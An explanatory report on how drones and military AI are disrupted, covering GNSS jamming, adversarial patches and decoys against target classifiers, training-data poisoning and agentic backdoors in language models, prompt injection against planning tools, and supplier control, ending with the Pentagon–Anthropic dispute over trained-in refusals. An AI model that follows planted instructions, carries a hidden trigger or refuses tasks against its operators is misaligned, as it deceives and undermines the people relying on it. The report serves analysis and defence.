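Officials have often blamed Russian interference, but their evidence varies a great deal, and Finland's is the strongest. Its police and border guards investigated four Ukrainian drones found in March and April, all carrying explosives. Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* reports their conclusion that strong jamming of satellite navigation in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, pushed the drones off course. The investigators examined the drones, analysed tracking data and exchanged information with Ukraine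 and other countries, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026). Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) describes how Finland's communications regulator separately recorded interference with aircraft navigation around the clock that spring and sent reports about it to Russia.

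Wind could push a drone far off course. A crosswind of 10 metres a second carries a drone 36 kilometres sideways in an hour if nothing corrects the drift, and Primorsk is only about 50 kilometres from the Finnish border. Some of Ukraine's targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from its territory, and over that distance a steady heading error of one degree puts a drone about 17 kilometres off course.

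Estonia's findings are less certain. In March the head of its security service said the drone that hit the power plant was Ukrainian. But prosecutors closed the case in October without establishing where it came from or how it got there, because too little of it survived (Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident*, 2026). After a NATO jet shot down another drone over Estonia on 19 May, the Estonian military said Russia had been jamming and spoofing GPS heavily at the time (Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). This makes interference a likely cause but does not show that it diverted that drone.

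By December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, still left the cause of the incursions open. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that he listed route-setting mistakes and the effects of Russian air defences as possible explanations. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia and reached Estonia on 11 November. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night during Ukrainian strikes on Russia.

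Latvia's military has been quicker to blame Russia. In June it concluded that Russian electronic warfare had sent a drone into Latvia, even though it did not yet know the drone's type or nationality, according to BB.lv's *Обломки сбитого дрона в Резекненском крае так и не нашли* (2026). It was more careful about a drone that NATO fighters shot down on 14 August. After searchers found the wreckage, the military identified the drone as Ukrainian and called Russian interference the probable cause, as Jauns.lv's *Сбитый в Балвском крае дрон оказался украинским* reports.

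Ukraine accuses Russia of redirecting the drones on purpose, but the public findings don't establish that. Jamming cannot steer a drone to a chosen destination, so the Finnish explanation doesn't require that anyone meant to hit Finland. Spoofing could steer a drone towards a neighbouring country, but a Russian unit that was only trying to protect a port might do the same by accident.

Ukraine's supporters have also asked it to plan for the interference. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said Ukraine must organise its attacks to minimise the risk of drones straying off course, according to European Pravda's *Finnish defence minister condemns Ukrainian drones entering Finnish airspace* (2026). An Estonian colonel said that Estonia had advised Ukraine to choose other routes. Both requests seem reasonable, because an army that knows an enemy jams a certain area can foresee that it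 will lose drones if it chooses a route through that area.

### How often it happens

Estonia has published the clearest count. Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times, on 12 days, and that six had crashed in the country. Forsal.pl's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* cites a Finnish military figure of about 2,500 Ukrainian drones sent towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week of March. Even if Ukraine had sent no others all year, the 39 entries would be 1.6% of the total and the six crashes 0.24%. The attacks continued for months, so the true shares are probably well below that. However, Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so it may have missed some drones.

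These percentages measure the danger to Estonia, not how often interference succeeds. Estonia's count leaves out drones that lost their way and fell into the sea or a Russian forest.

Loss of signal and misdirection are therefore ordinary events in this war. Takeovers are much harder to find. Companies sell equipment that can take over the control links of some commercial drones and land them, so takeovers are practical against weakly protected targets. But none of the military cases described here clearly involved an enemy giving a weapon new commands. Even the Iranian engineer said his side had not needed to break into the RQ-170's control signals.

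No enemy in these cases took over an armed weapon and fired it at its owner. The closest case is a Ukrainian drone that came down in a friendly country with a live warhead. Such a takeover may have happened in secret, since an army that could do this would want to hide the method so that it kept working, and the victim would have little reason to publicise it.

### What protects the links, and what doesn't

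Encryption keeps an enemy from reading a message, and authentication, a coded proof of who sent it, prevents forgery. In 2009, US forces found that militants in Iraq had been using cheap software to record unencrypted video from Predator drones, though the militants could not steer the aircraft.

Neither protection stops jamming, because a drone cannot act on an order it never receives. Both also depend on secret keys, which an enemy might recover from a crashed drone, and on sound software to process the radio messages. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded software built with mathematical proofs to resist intrusion. A 2016 post on the Oxford University Politics Blog warns that a weapon that learns, if protected this well, might also stop obeying its owner. The warning seems exaggerated for encryption alone, since the owner still holds the keys.

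Satellite signals can carry authentication too. Humphreys urged the US government in 2012 to add it to civil GPS, and Europe's Galileo began offering it in 2025. Authentication makes a receiver harder to spoof but no harder to jam. Special antennas help against both by rejecting signals from the direction of a jammer. Russia has fitted these antennas to many of its attack drones, so Ukraine has had to find stronger or better-placed transmitters.

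A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio command link. It unwinds the thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries orders and video. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use many of these drones because radio jamming does not affect them. The operator can also call off an attack until the last moment. But the spool adds weight, the cable can snag or snap, and it may lead enemy troops back to the operator. Most of these drones reach perhaps 10 to 20 kilometres, and the longest-range versions several times that, which is too short for an attack on Primorsk.

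Over longer distances, a drone can navigate by comparing what its camera sees with stored images of the ground. An enemy cannot jam this by radio. But fog, darkness and snow can hide landmarks, and open water has none, a serious drawback over the Gulf of Finland. Inertial sensors work in any weather, but their small errors build up over a flight. Humphreys told Congress that GPS was fundamental to civil drones because it did not depend on visible landmarks and its errors did not build up. A drone that carries all three can check each against the others, though Humphreys warned that no defence against spoofing is foolproof. An enemy can also try to deceive the cameras, a problem that the software that recognises targets has to handle.

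### Less radio means less chance of recall

Removing the control link, as Heins proposes, would give an enemy less to attack but leave the owner less able to stop the weapon. This trade-off already applies to many drones in Ukraine in the last few hundred metres of flight. The operator marks a target, and software steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the link. If the operator then sees that the target is friendly, an order to break off may not reach the drone.

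In *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (Defense One, 2015), Scharre argued that an enemy who wants to use a remotely piloted aircraft must replicate its controls and fly it. If the weapon is autonomous, the enemy only has to change its high-level instructions, and the weapon does the rest. More autonomy may therefore make a takeover less likely but worse. Scharre added that a software off switch works only if the link is up and the weapon still responds to commands.

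A rough calculation shows when a link makes a weapon safer. Let m be the chance that the weapon goes wrong by itself, r the chance that an order to stop gets through in time, and h the chance that an enemy uses the link to take the weapon over. The link prevents harm with probability m × r and causes it with probability h. If both kinds of harm are equally bad, the link is worth having for safety only if

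h < m × r.

If a weapon goes wrong on 1% of missions and half of all stop orders get through, a recall link makes it safer as long as enemies take it over on fewer than 0.5% of missions. If jamming lets only 10% of stop orders through, that limit falls to 0.1%. An enemy who takes over a weapon can choose the worst possible target. If that makes a takeover five times as harmful as an ordinary fault, the two limits fall to 0.1% and 0.02%. By this measure, a recall link is least valuable where jamming is heaviest, which is also where a weapon is most likely to go off course.

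One compromise is a link that accepts only an order to stop, like the receive-only antenna that Heins suggested. An intruder who forged that order could waste the weapon but not redirect it.

Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when its link fails. A drone that flies home may be open to the trick that the Iranian engineer described, and one that lands may give the enemy a working copy. A drone that carries on cannot be called off if friendly troops have since reached the target. A recall order is unlikely to reach a drone 1,000 kilometres away under heavy jamming, so the owner controls it mostly through decisions made before launch, such as the route, the fuel load and the areas where the warhead must stay unarmed.

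## Deceiving or corrupting the software that chooses targets

An enemy can't jam or forge commands to a weapon that flies without a radio link, but the weapon depends on its own software to find the target. An enemy can mislead that software by changing what the weapon's sensors pick up or by tampering with the examples the software learned from. A weapon ordered to attack enemy tanks, for example, still carries out the order but misidentifies which objects are enemy tanks.

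### From picture to target

Most target recognition software is a trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into categories. It receives a camera image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The classifier multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through further layers of the same kind. The last layer produces a score for each category, such as "tank" or "truck". An object detector also marks where each object is and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The software keeps only detections whose confidence is above a threshold, often 0.5.

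Engineers give the program thousands of labelled images, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the program's errors. The trained program can be very accurate on images like those in the training set, but its weights reflect whatever happened to separate the categories in those images. If most of the tanks stood on muddy ground, mud may raise the score for "tank".

### Why many tiny changes add up

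The simplest classifier has a single layer, and its score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is an input and each w is its weight. Suppose it reports a tank whenever the score is above zero. An enemy who knows the weights can lower the score by reducing every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and raising every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, so

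shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 100,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score moves by 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.001 = 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a person would probably not notice a change of 0.01, but making that change to every input could move the score from 0.5 to −0.5. Under the usual conversion formula, the probability of a tank would then fall from 62% to 38%.

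Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because most of it cancels out. If the weights are equal in size and the changes go up or down at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.001 × √100,000, or about 0.003, which is roughly 300 times smaller. A classifier can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google proposed an explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier fail. They argued that modern networks, though they have many layers and are not linear, often behave roughly linearly over small changes to the input.

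An enemy on the ground can print a pattern that changes a few pixels in a drone's camera image by a large amount, but can't adjust every pixel. Changing 2,000 of the 100,000 inputs by 0.5 each also moves the score by 1. A patch covering 2% of the image could therefore move the score as much as an invisible change to the whole image, though people would see the patch.

### Printed patterns outdoors

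The early demonstrations used road signs. DARPA (2019) cited a visually altered stop sign that software read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, published in 2019, reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions.

Attacks were less successful in a larger test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published methods of hiding traffic signs from four commercial car models without knowing what software the cars used. Only two of the 30 combinations of sign, method and car worked, though those two were highly reliable. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly used academic software.

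One likely reason for the failures is that commercial cars often remember a sign until they have passed it. A pattern that hides a sign then has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, but a fake sign has to work only once. If a pattern works with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of fooling an object detector in each video frame, independently of the other frames. Over 20 frames, hiding an object succeeds only 12% of the time because it must work in every frame, while faking one almost always succeeds because it needs to work only once. Successive frames are not independent in practice, so the true gap is smaller. The same logic should apply to a weapon that remembers the targets it has detected, which would make it easier to lure than to hide from.

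Tests from the air are closer to the military case. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, assumed an attacker who knew the detector completely. They report tests with printed patterns, about 1.2 metres by 0.8, on the roofs of cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the place. These figures measure confidence, not the share of cars missed. A detector with a normal confidence of 0.8 would drop to between 0.16 and 0.6, so it would still report some of the cars. Strips laid around a car worked best in simulation but did worse than roof patterns in the field. The field data may be older than 2026, because the paper credits them to another work.

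Attackers who don't know the detector can design a camouflage pattern against a similar one and hope it fools both. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), such camouflage cut the precision of detectors it wasn't designed against by at least 47.1%, but the physical test used 3D-printed models instead of real vehicles. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) found that precision fell by an average of 0.37 across several detectors, but by only 0.18 for the most robust one. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that distance, fog and rain can all weaken a pattern by obscuring its details.

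Combat combines these difficulties, so patterns will probably work less often there than in most published tests. The main exception is an enemy who recovers an unexploded drone and extracts its software. Until the owner changed the software, that enemy would have the full knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed.

### Decoys and dazzle paint

An ordinary decoy can be made without knowing the model's weights, because it looks like a real target to both people and software. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that Russia uses Chinese-made inflatable copies of aircraft, tanks and air defence systems. Some of the inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, and manufacturers advertise models that imitate the heat and radio signals of the original. Ukraine uses wooden replicas. If a weapon cannot distinguish decoys from real vehicles and there are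 three decoys for every real one, three shots in four are wasted on average.

Drones can also serve as decoys. Two Ukrainian military sources told Euromaidan Press that unarmed drones draw Russian fire so that armed ones can pass while the defenders reload (*Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*, 2025).

Some newer decoys seem to be meant to fool software. According to *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Russian troops have set up pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine. The decoys are probably there to distract Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets by themselves. UNN says there are no reliable data on whether this works.

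In mid-2026, Russian trucks also began to appear in bold stripes. Russia had already painted some aircraft to confuse image-matching missile seekers, according to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas spoofing demonstrations, explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so an AI that encounters one "may not realize what it is looking at".

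The stripes are cruder than the laboratory patterns because they only have to be unfamiliar to the model, without exploiting its particular weights. They are therefore cheap and don't depend on which model is used, but developers can easily counter them by adding pictures of striped trucks to the training data. An expert interviewed by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, expects any one pattern to work only briefly. The stripes also make a truck easier to spot for the human pilots who still fly most drones.

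### Tampering with the training data

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. One aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple classifiers of clothing and handwritten digits worked 97% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

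Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the much larger training sets of large language models do not dilute the effect of a few bad documents. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

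At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the required share had stayed the same, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

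Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, went further on both points. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. In the more successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and ordinary ability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

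The 92.7% figure could correspond to a success rate as low as 8% per try. That would be enough for an attacker who needs one success among thousands of users, but not for one who needs a particular weapon to fail at a particular moment. The attack also used about 100 million tokens (word fragments) of poisoned text, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. It still worked occasionally at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, which is close to the 250-document amount.

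Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off one planted at the preceding stage. The two results are compatible because the backdoors entered at different stages and the tests differed. So a developer cannot assume that clean training will undo earlier tampering.

It is unclear how much of this applies to weapons. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can post, whereas target classifiers usually learn from smaller collections that armed forces and their contractors assemble. An enemy would probably need help from a supplier or insider to tamper with the data. Tampering is harder to prevent when an army retrains its software on battlefield footage, because the enemy can stage scenes for the cameras.

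### Text that an agent mistakes for orders

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it has to work on as one stream of text. Ordinary software can keep commands and data strictly separate, but a language model has no equally firm barrier between them. Developers train it to give priority to the operator, but this is a learned tendency, and the model may still follow a sentence in a document that is phrased as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker can do it without access to the model, by putting text where the model will read it.

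Military planning tools are especially exposed to deception because much of their material comes from the enemy, including intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that staff at a US-led exercise in Morocco used Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing battlefield data. According to military and industry sources, its interface relies on Anthropic's Claude language model, which lets staff ask about the data in plain English. Staff reached a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier, and a person approved the target. Three minutes leaves little time to check where a piece of information came from, though CBS News does not report any attempt to mislead the system.

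Planted text can also do harm by being false, even if it contains no instructions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an attack on systems that look up documents before answering, in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. Armies have planted false documents on each other for centuries. Intelligence officers know to ask who wrote a report and why, but they can more easily forget to ask when they read a fluent summary of many reports.

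The possible harm depends mostly on what the tool can do. If it only writes summaries, a planted sentence can mislead an officer, who may still notice. If it can also assign drones to targets, the sentence could lead to an attack before anyone has read it. An army could bar any agent that reads untrusted text from sending orders, and could show officers the original documents next to each summary. Both measures take time, and saving time is the main reason to use such a tool.

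### A miss or a strike on a friend

Most of these deceptions make a weapon miss. An enemy can paint its own trucks and put up decoys, but it has little control over how the other side's troops look. For a deceived weapon to strike its owner's forces, friendly troops must be within its reach, the software must classify them as enemies, and other safeguards, such as a boundary on the map, must fail. If the chances of these are 5%, 10% and 10%, and they are independent, all three would happen together in an average of one in 2,000 missions. An enemy who can choose when to attempt the deception would succeed more often.

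Hiding a target can also endanger friendly troops indirectly. An autonomous weapon that fails to recognise the tanks it was sent to attack may keep searching until it finds friendly ones. Decoys carry a similar risk if the enemy places them close to friendly positions.

A backdoor is better suited to turning a weapon on its owner, because the attacker chooses the trigger. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger was one that the victim's own machine supplied. The military counterpart would be a feature that friendly vehicles normally have. But such a trigger would be fairly easy to discover, since any sensible test of a target classifier includes many pictures of the owner's vehicles. A rare trigger would be more likely to go unnoticed in testing, but someone would have to get it onto or near friendly vehicles during the fighting. No public case shows anyone using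 either kind of trigger against a fielded weapon.

### Defences and their costs

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the armed services to design AI in weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", but it does not prescribe a method.

One established defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate deceptive images and train the classifier on them with the correct labels. Earlier research cited in *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that this can reduce accuracy on ordinary images by up to 20%. Wang, Lau and colleagues also got unstable results when they tried it with fewer than 1,000 training images, a realistic number for a specialised aerial detector.

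An alternative defence is to black out the background of some training images and paste random patches onto the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself. In outdoor tests, printed patterns cut an undefended detector's confidence from 0.83 to 0.01 but the defended one's only from 0.92 to 0.75. In simulation, an attacker who knew about the defence got the confidence down to 0.62, and the best variant of the attack got it down to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. The defence also made the detector less confident in images with motion blur, which is common in pictures from a fast drone. With blur and no pattern, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector.

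A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the result. In the linear example, changes of 0.01 per input can move the score by at most 1, so an image that scores 1.5 is safe from all of them. Proofs are harder for deep networks. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, but Wang, Lau and colleagues call it impractical for object detection because it needs thousands of runs per video frame. A bound also covers only the kind of change it was calculated for, so it would not help against a dummy tank.

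Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, but the benefit depends on how the weapon combines them. Suppose an enemy can fool a camera 20% of the time and a radar 20% of the time, independently:

| Rule for attacking | Weapon accepts a false target | Weapon overlooks a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report a target | 4% | 36% |
| Either sensor is enough | 36% | 4% |

An army that mainly fears hitting its own troops should require several sensors to agree on a target and accept that it will miss more enemy targets. This defence is weaker against decoys that imitate a target's heat and radio signals as well as its shape, because they can fool several sensors at once.

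The basic precaution against poisoning is to record where everything came from. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy's research office, calls for logs that document the origin of data, software and hardware from before purchase until delivery. Investigators can use such logs to trace tampering and remove the affected data, but not to confirm that an image from a trusted contractor is sound.

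### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019, when most defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* describes the goals as a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable and defences that work against broad categories of attack. The programme's public products are mainly tools for researchers:

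- Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches work in the real world
- training material from Google Research, with sample defences to practise on

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed defences from its GARD programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. GARD's tools have made it easier to compare defences, but the results from Wang, Lau and colleagues suggest that guaranteed robustness against deception is still some way off.

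The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whether attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team's targets are autonomous ground and air vehicles that the US military could deploy within one to three years. AFCEA, a US military communications association, reported that the plan included four exercises over nine months, with repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems are taking part, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's FAQ (2025) excludes language models, so SABER covers target recognition but not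 planning tools that work like Maven's interface.

According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. Russia has at least tried to deceive AI in combat with striped trucks and mannequins, but no one has published a measured success rate for either. DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results yet, and it may keep the details secret because they would show an enemy which attacks work.

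## Suppliers and insiders with access to the weapon

The companies that build and maintain a weapon, and the officials who command it, can tamper with it without having to get past its defences, as an enemy would. Their aims may differ from those of the state as a whole, and an enemy can bribe them or plant agents among them.

### What a supplier can still do after delivery

Few modern weapons are finished when the buyer receives them. Five kinds of access commonly continue:

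- Software updates repair flaws and add functions. New code can change anything that the software controls, including what the weapon attacks.
- Spare parts keep it working.
- Cloud hosting means that some of the software runs on the supplier's computers, and the weapon or its operators connect to it.
- Mission data are the files that sensors use to recognise things, such as the radar signals of each type of enemy missile battery.
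- Signing keys are secret numbers that prove an update is genuine. A well-designed weapon installs only signed code, so anyone with the key can produce code that it will accept.

| Access | Stop the weapon | Degrade it | Redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Yes, at the next update | Yes | Yes, if the owner cannot inspect the code |
| Spare parts | Slowly | Yes | No, unless someone tampers with a part |
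| Cloud hosting | At once, if the weapon needs the service | Yes | Yes, if the hosted software chooses targets |
| Mission data | Rarely | Yes | Partly, by making a friend look like an enemy |
| Signing keys | Only with a way to deliver code | Only with a way to deliver code | Only with a way to deliver code |

Withholding spare parts disables a fleet gradually. If a fleet without parts loses a fraction d of its working aircraft each month, a fraction (1 − d)ᵗ still works after t months. At 5% a month, 40 aircraft shrink to about 22 in a year. Determined owners can keep aircraft flying longer. Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution ended the supply of parts, and it kept some of them flying for four decades by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own.

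When a supplier refuses a service, the effect is immediate. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet near Crimea so that uncrewed boats could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk has said that he refused, and the attack failed.

To redirect a weapon, somebody has to get false code or data into it, which takes more than refusing to help. A digital signature doesn't protect against false code if the supplier signs it. In 2020 Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a US software company, which signed the update and sent it to about 18,000 customers.

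### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded at about the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. By 20 September Lebanon's health minister had counted 37 deaths, including at least two children, and about 3,000 injuries. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged in November that he had approved the operation.

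Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. Reuters reported that the group put the new pagers through airport-style scanners and found nothing suspicious. Former Israeli agents told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the walkie-talkie operation had begun about ten years earlier, so years of normal service did not prove that the equipment was safe.

The pager attack on Hezbollah is the clearest case of a supplier turning equipment on its users, although pagers are not weapons. An army's exposure to this kind of attack depends on how it buys equipment. A government that orders from an ally can visit the factory and follow a shipment. Hezbollah, which was under US sanctions, had to buy through intermediaries that it could not easily check. Drone makers in Russia and Ukraine also buy many foreign parts through intermediaries, so they are probably more exposed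 than a large Western air force. In February 2025 Russian media reported that donated video goggles had exploded when Russian drone operators switched them on.

### Whether the F-35 has a kill switch

In early March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine for about a week, and European politicians asked whether Washington could also disable their F-35s, which are US-built stealth fighters. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the "kill switch" was more than a rumour. But he then described only how Washington could keep the jets on the ground, by denying access to the system that plans their missions.

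The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said the jet has no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and Switzerland's defence ministry also denied the claim. No public evidence contradicts them. But most buyers cannot check for themselves, because the United States decided in 2009 not to give its partners the jet's source code.

A hidden switch would also be a bad choice for the United States. American pilots fly the same aircraft, so an enemy who found the switch might be able to use it against them. If the United States used the switch against an ally even once, it would ruin its own arms exports.

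The partners do depend on US support, though. Specialists at an air base in Florida prepare the partners' mission data or help them prepare it. Without new data, an F-35 would still fly, but it would gradually get worse at recognising enemy radars as those changed. The partners also draw spare parts from a shared pool that the United States manages. Even with full access to that pool, the US fleet could fly at least one of its assigned missions only about 55% of the time in March 2023, according to GAO, partly because of maintenance problems. A partner without access would presumably do worse within months. Israel, which has its own arrangements for software and maintenance, is better protected than most.

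The United States could therefore degrade an ally's F-35s and, given time, ground most of them. For a country fighting a long war without US approval, that might matter almost as much as a kill switch would. No public evidence suggests that the United States could make an F-35 attack its owner.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon complained of depending on a supplier, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what went wrong.

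In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, the company thought that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not anticipated.

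Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. In early March, he formally designated the company under two separate laws.

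Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

In the litigation, Anthropic answered the fear of a mid-operation shutdown with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and cannot see what users type. The government did not rebut this evidence. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two limits were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on a deployed model.

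The government then pointed to what Anthropic might do before delivering a model. Anthropic described this new position, in a filing quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, as a fear that it would secretly build limits into a future model and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing in July.

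### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She found that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticism protected by the First Amendment and had denied the company a hearing beforehand.

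Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which would make little sense if he expected sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

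The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The law in the case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Training a model to refuse certain tasks could therefore count. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions.

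The majority's argument about security runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude.
2. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users on more than one occasion.
3. A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.
4. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would enforce its contract limits through training, and that a defence system built on Claude might, in the court's phrase, "fail to engage".

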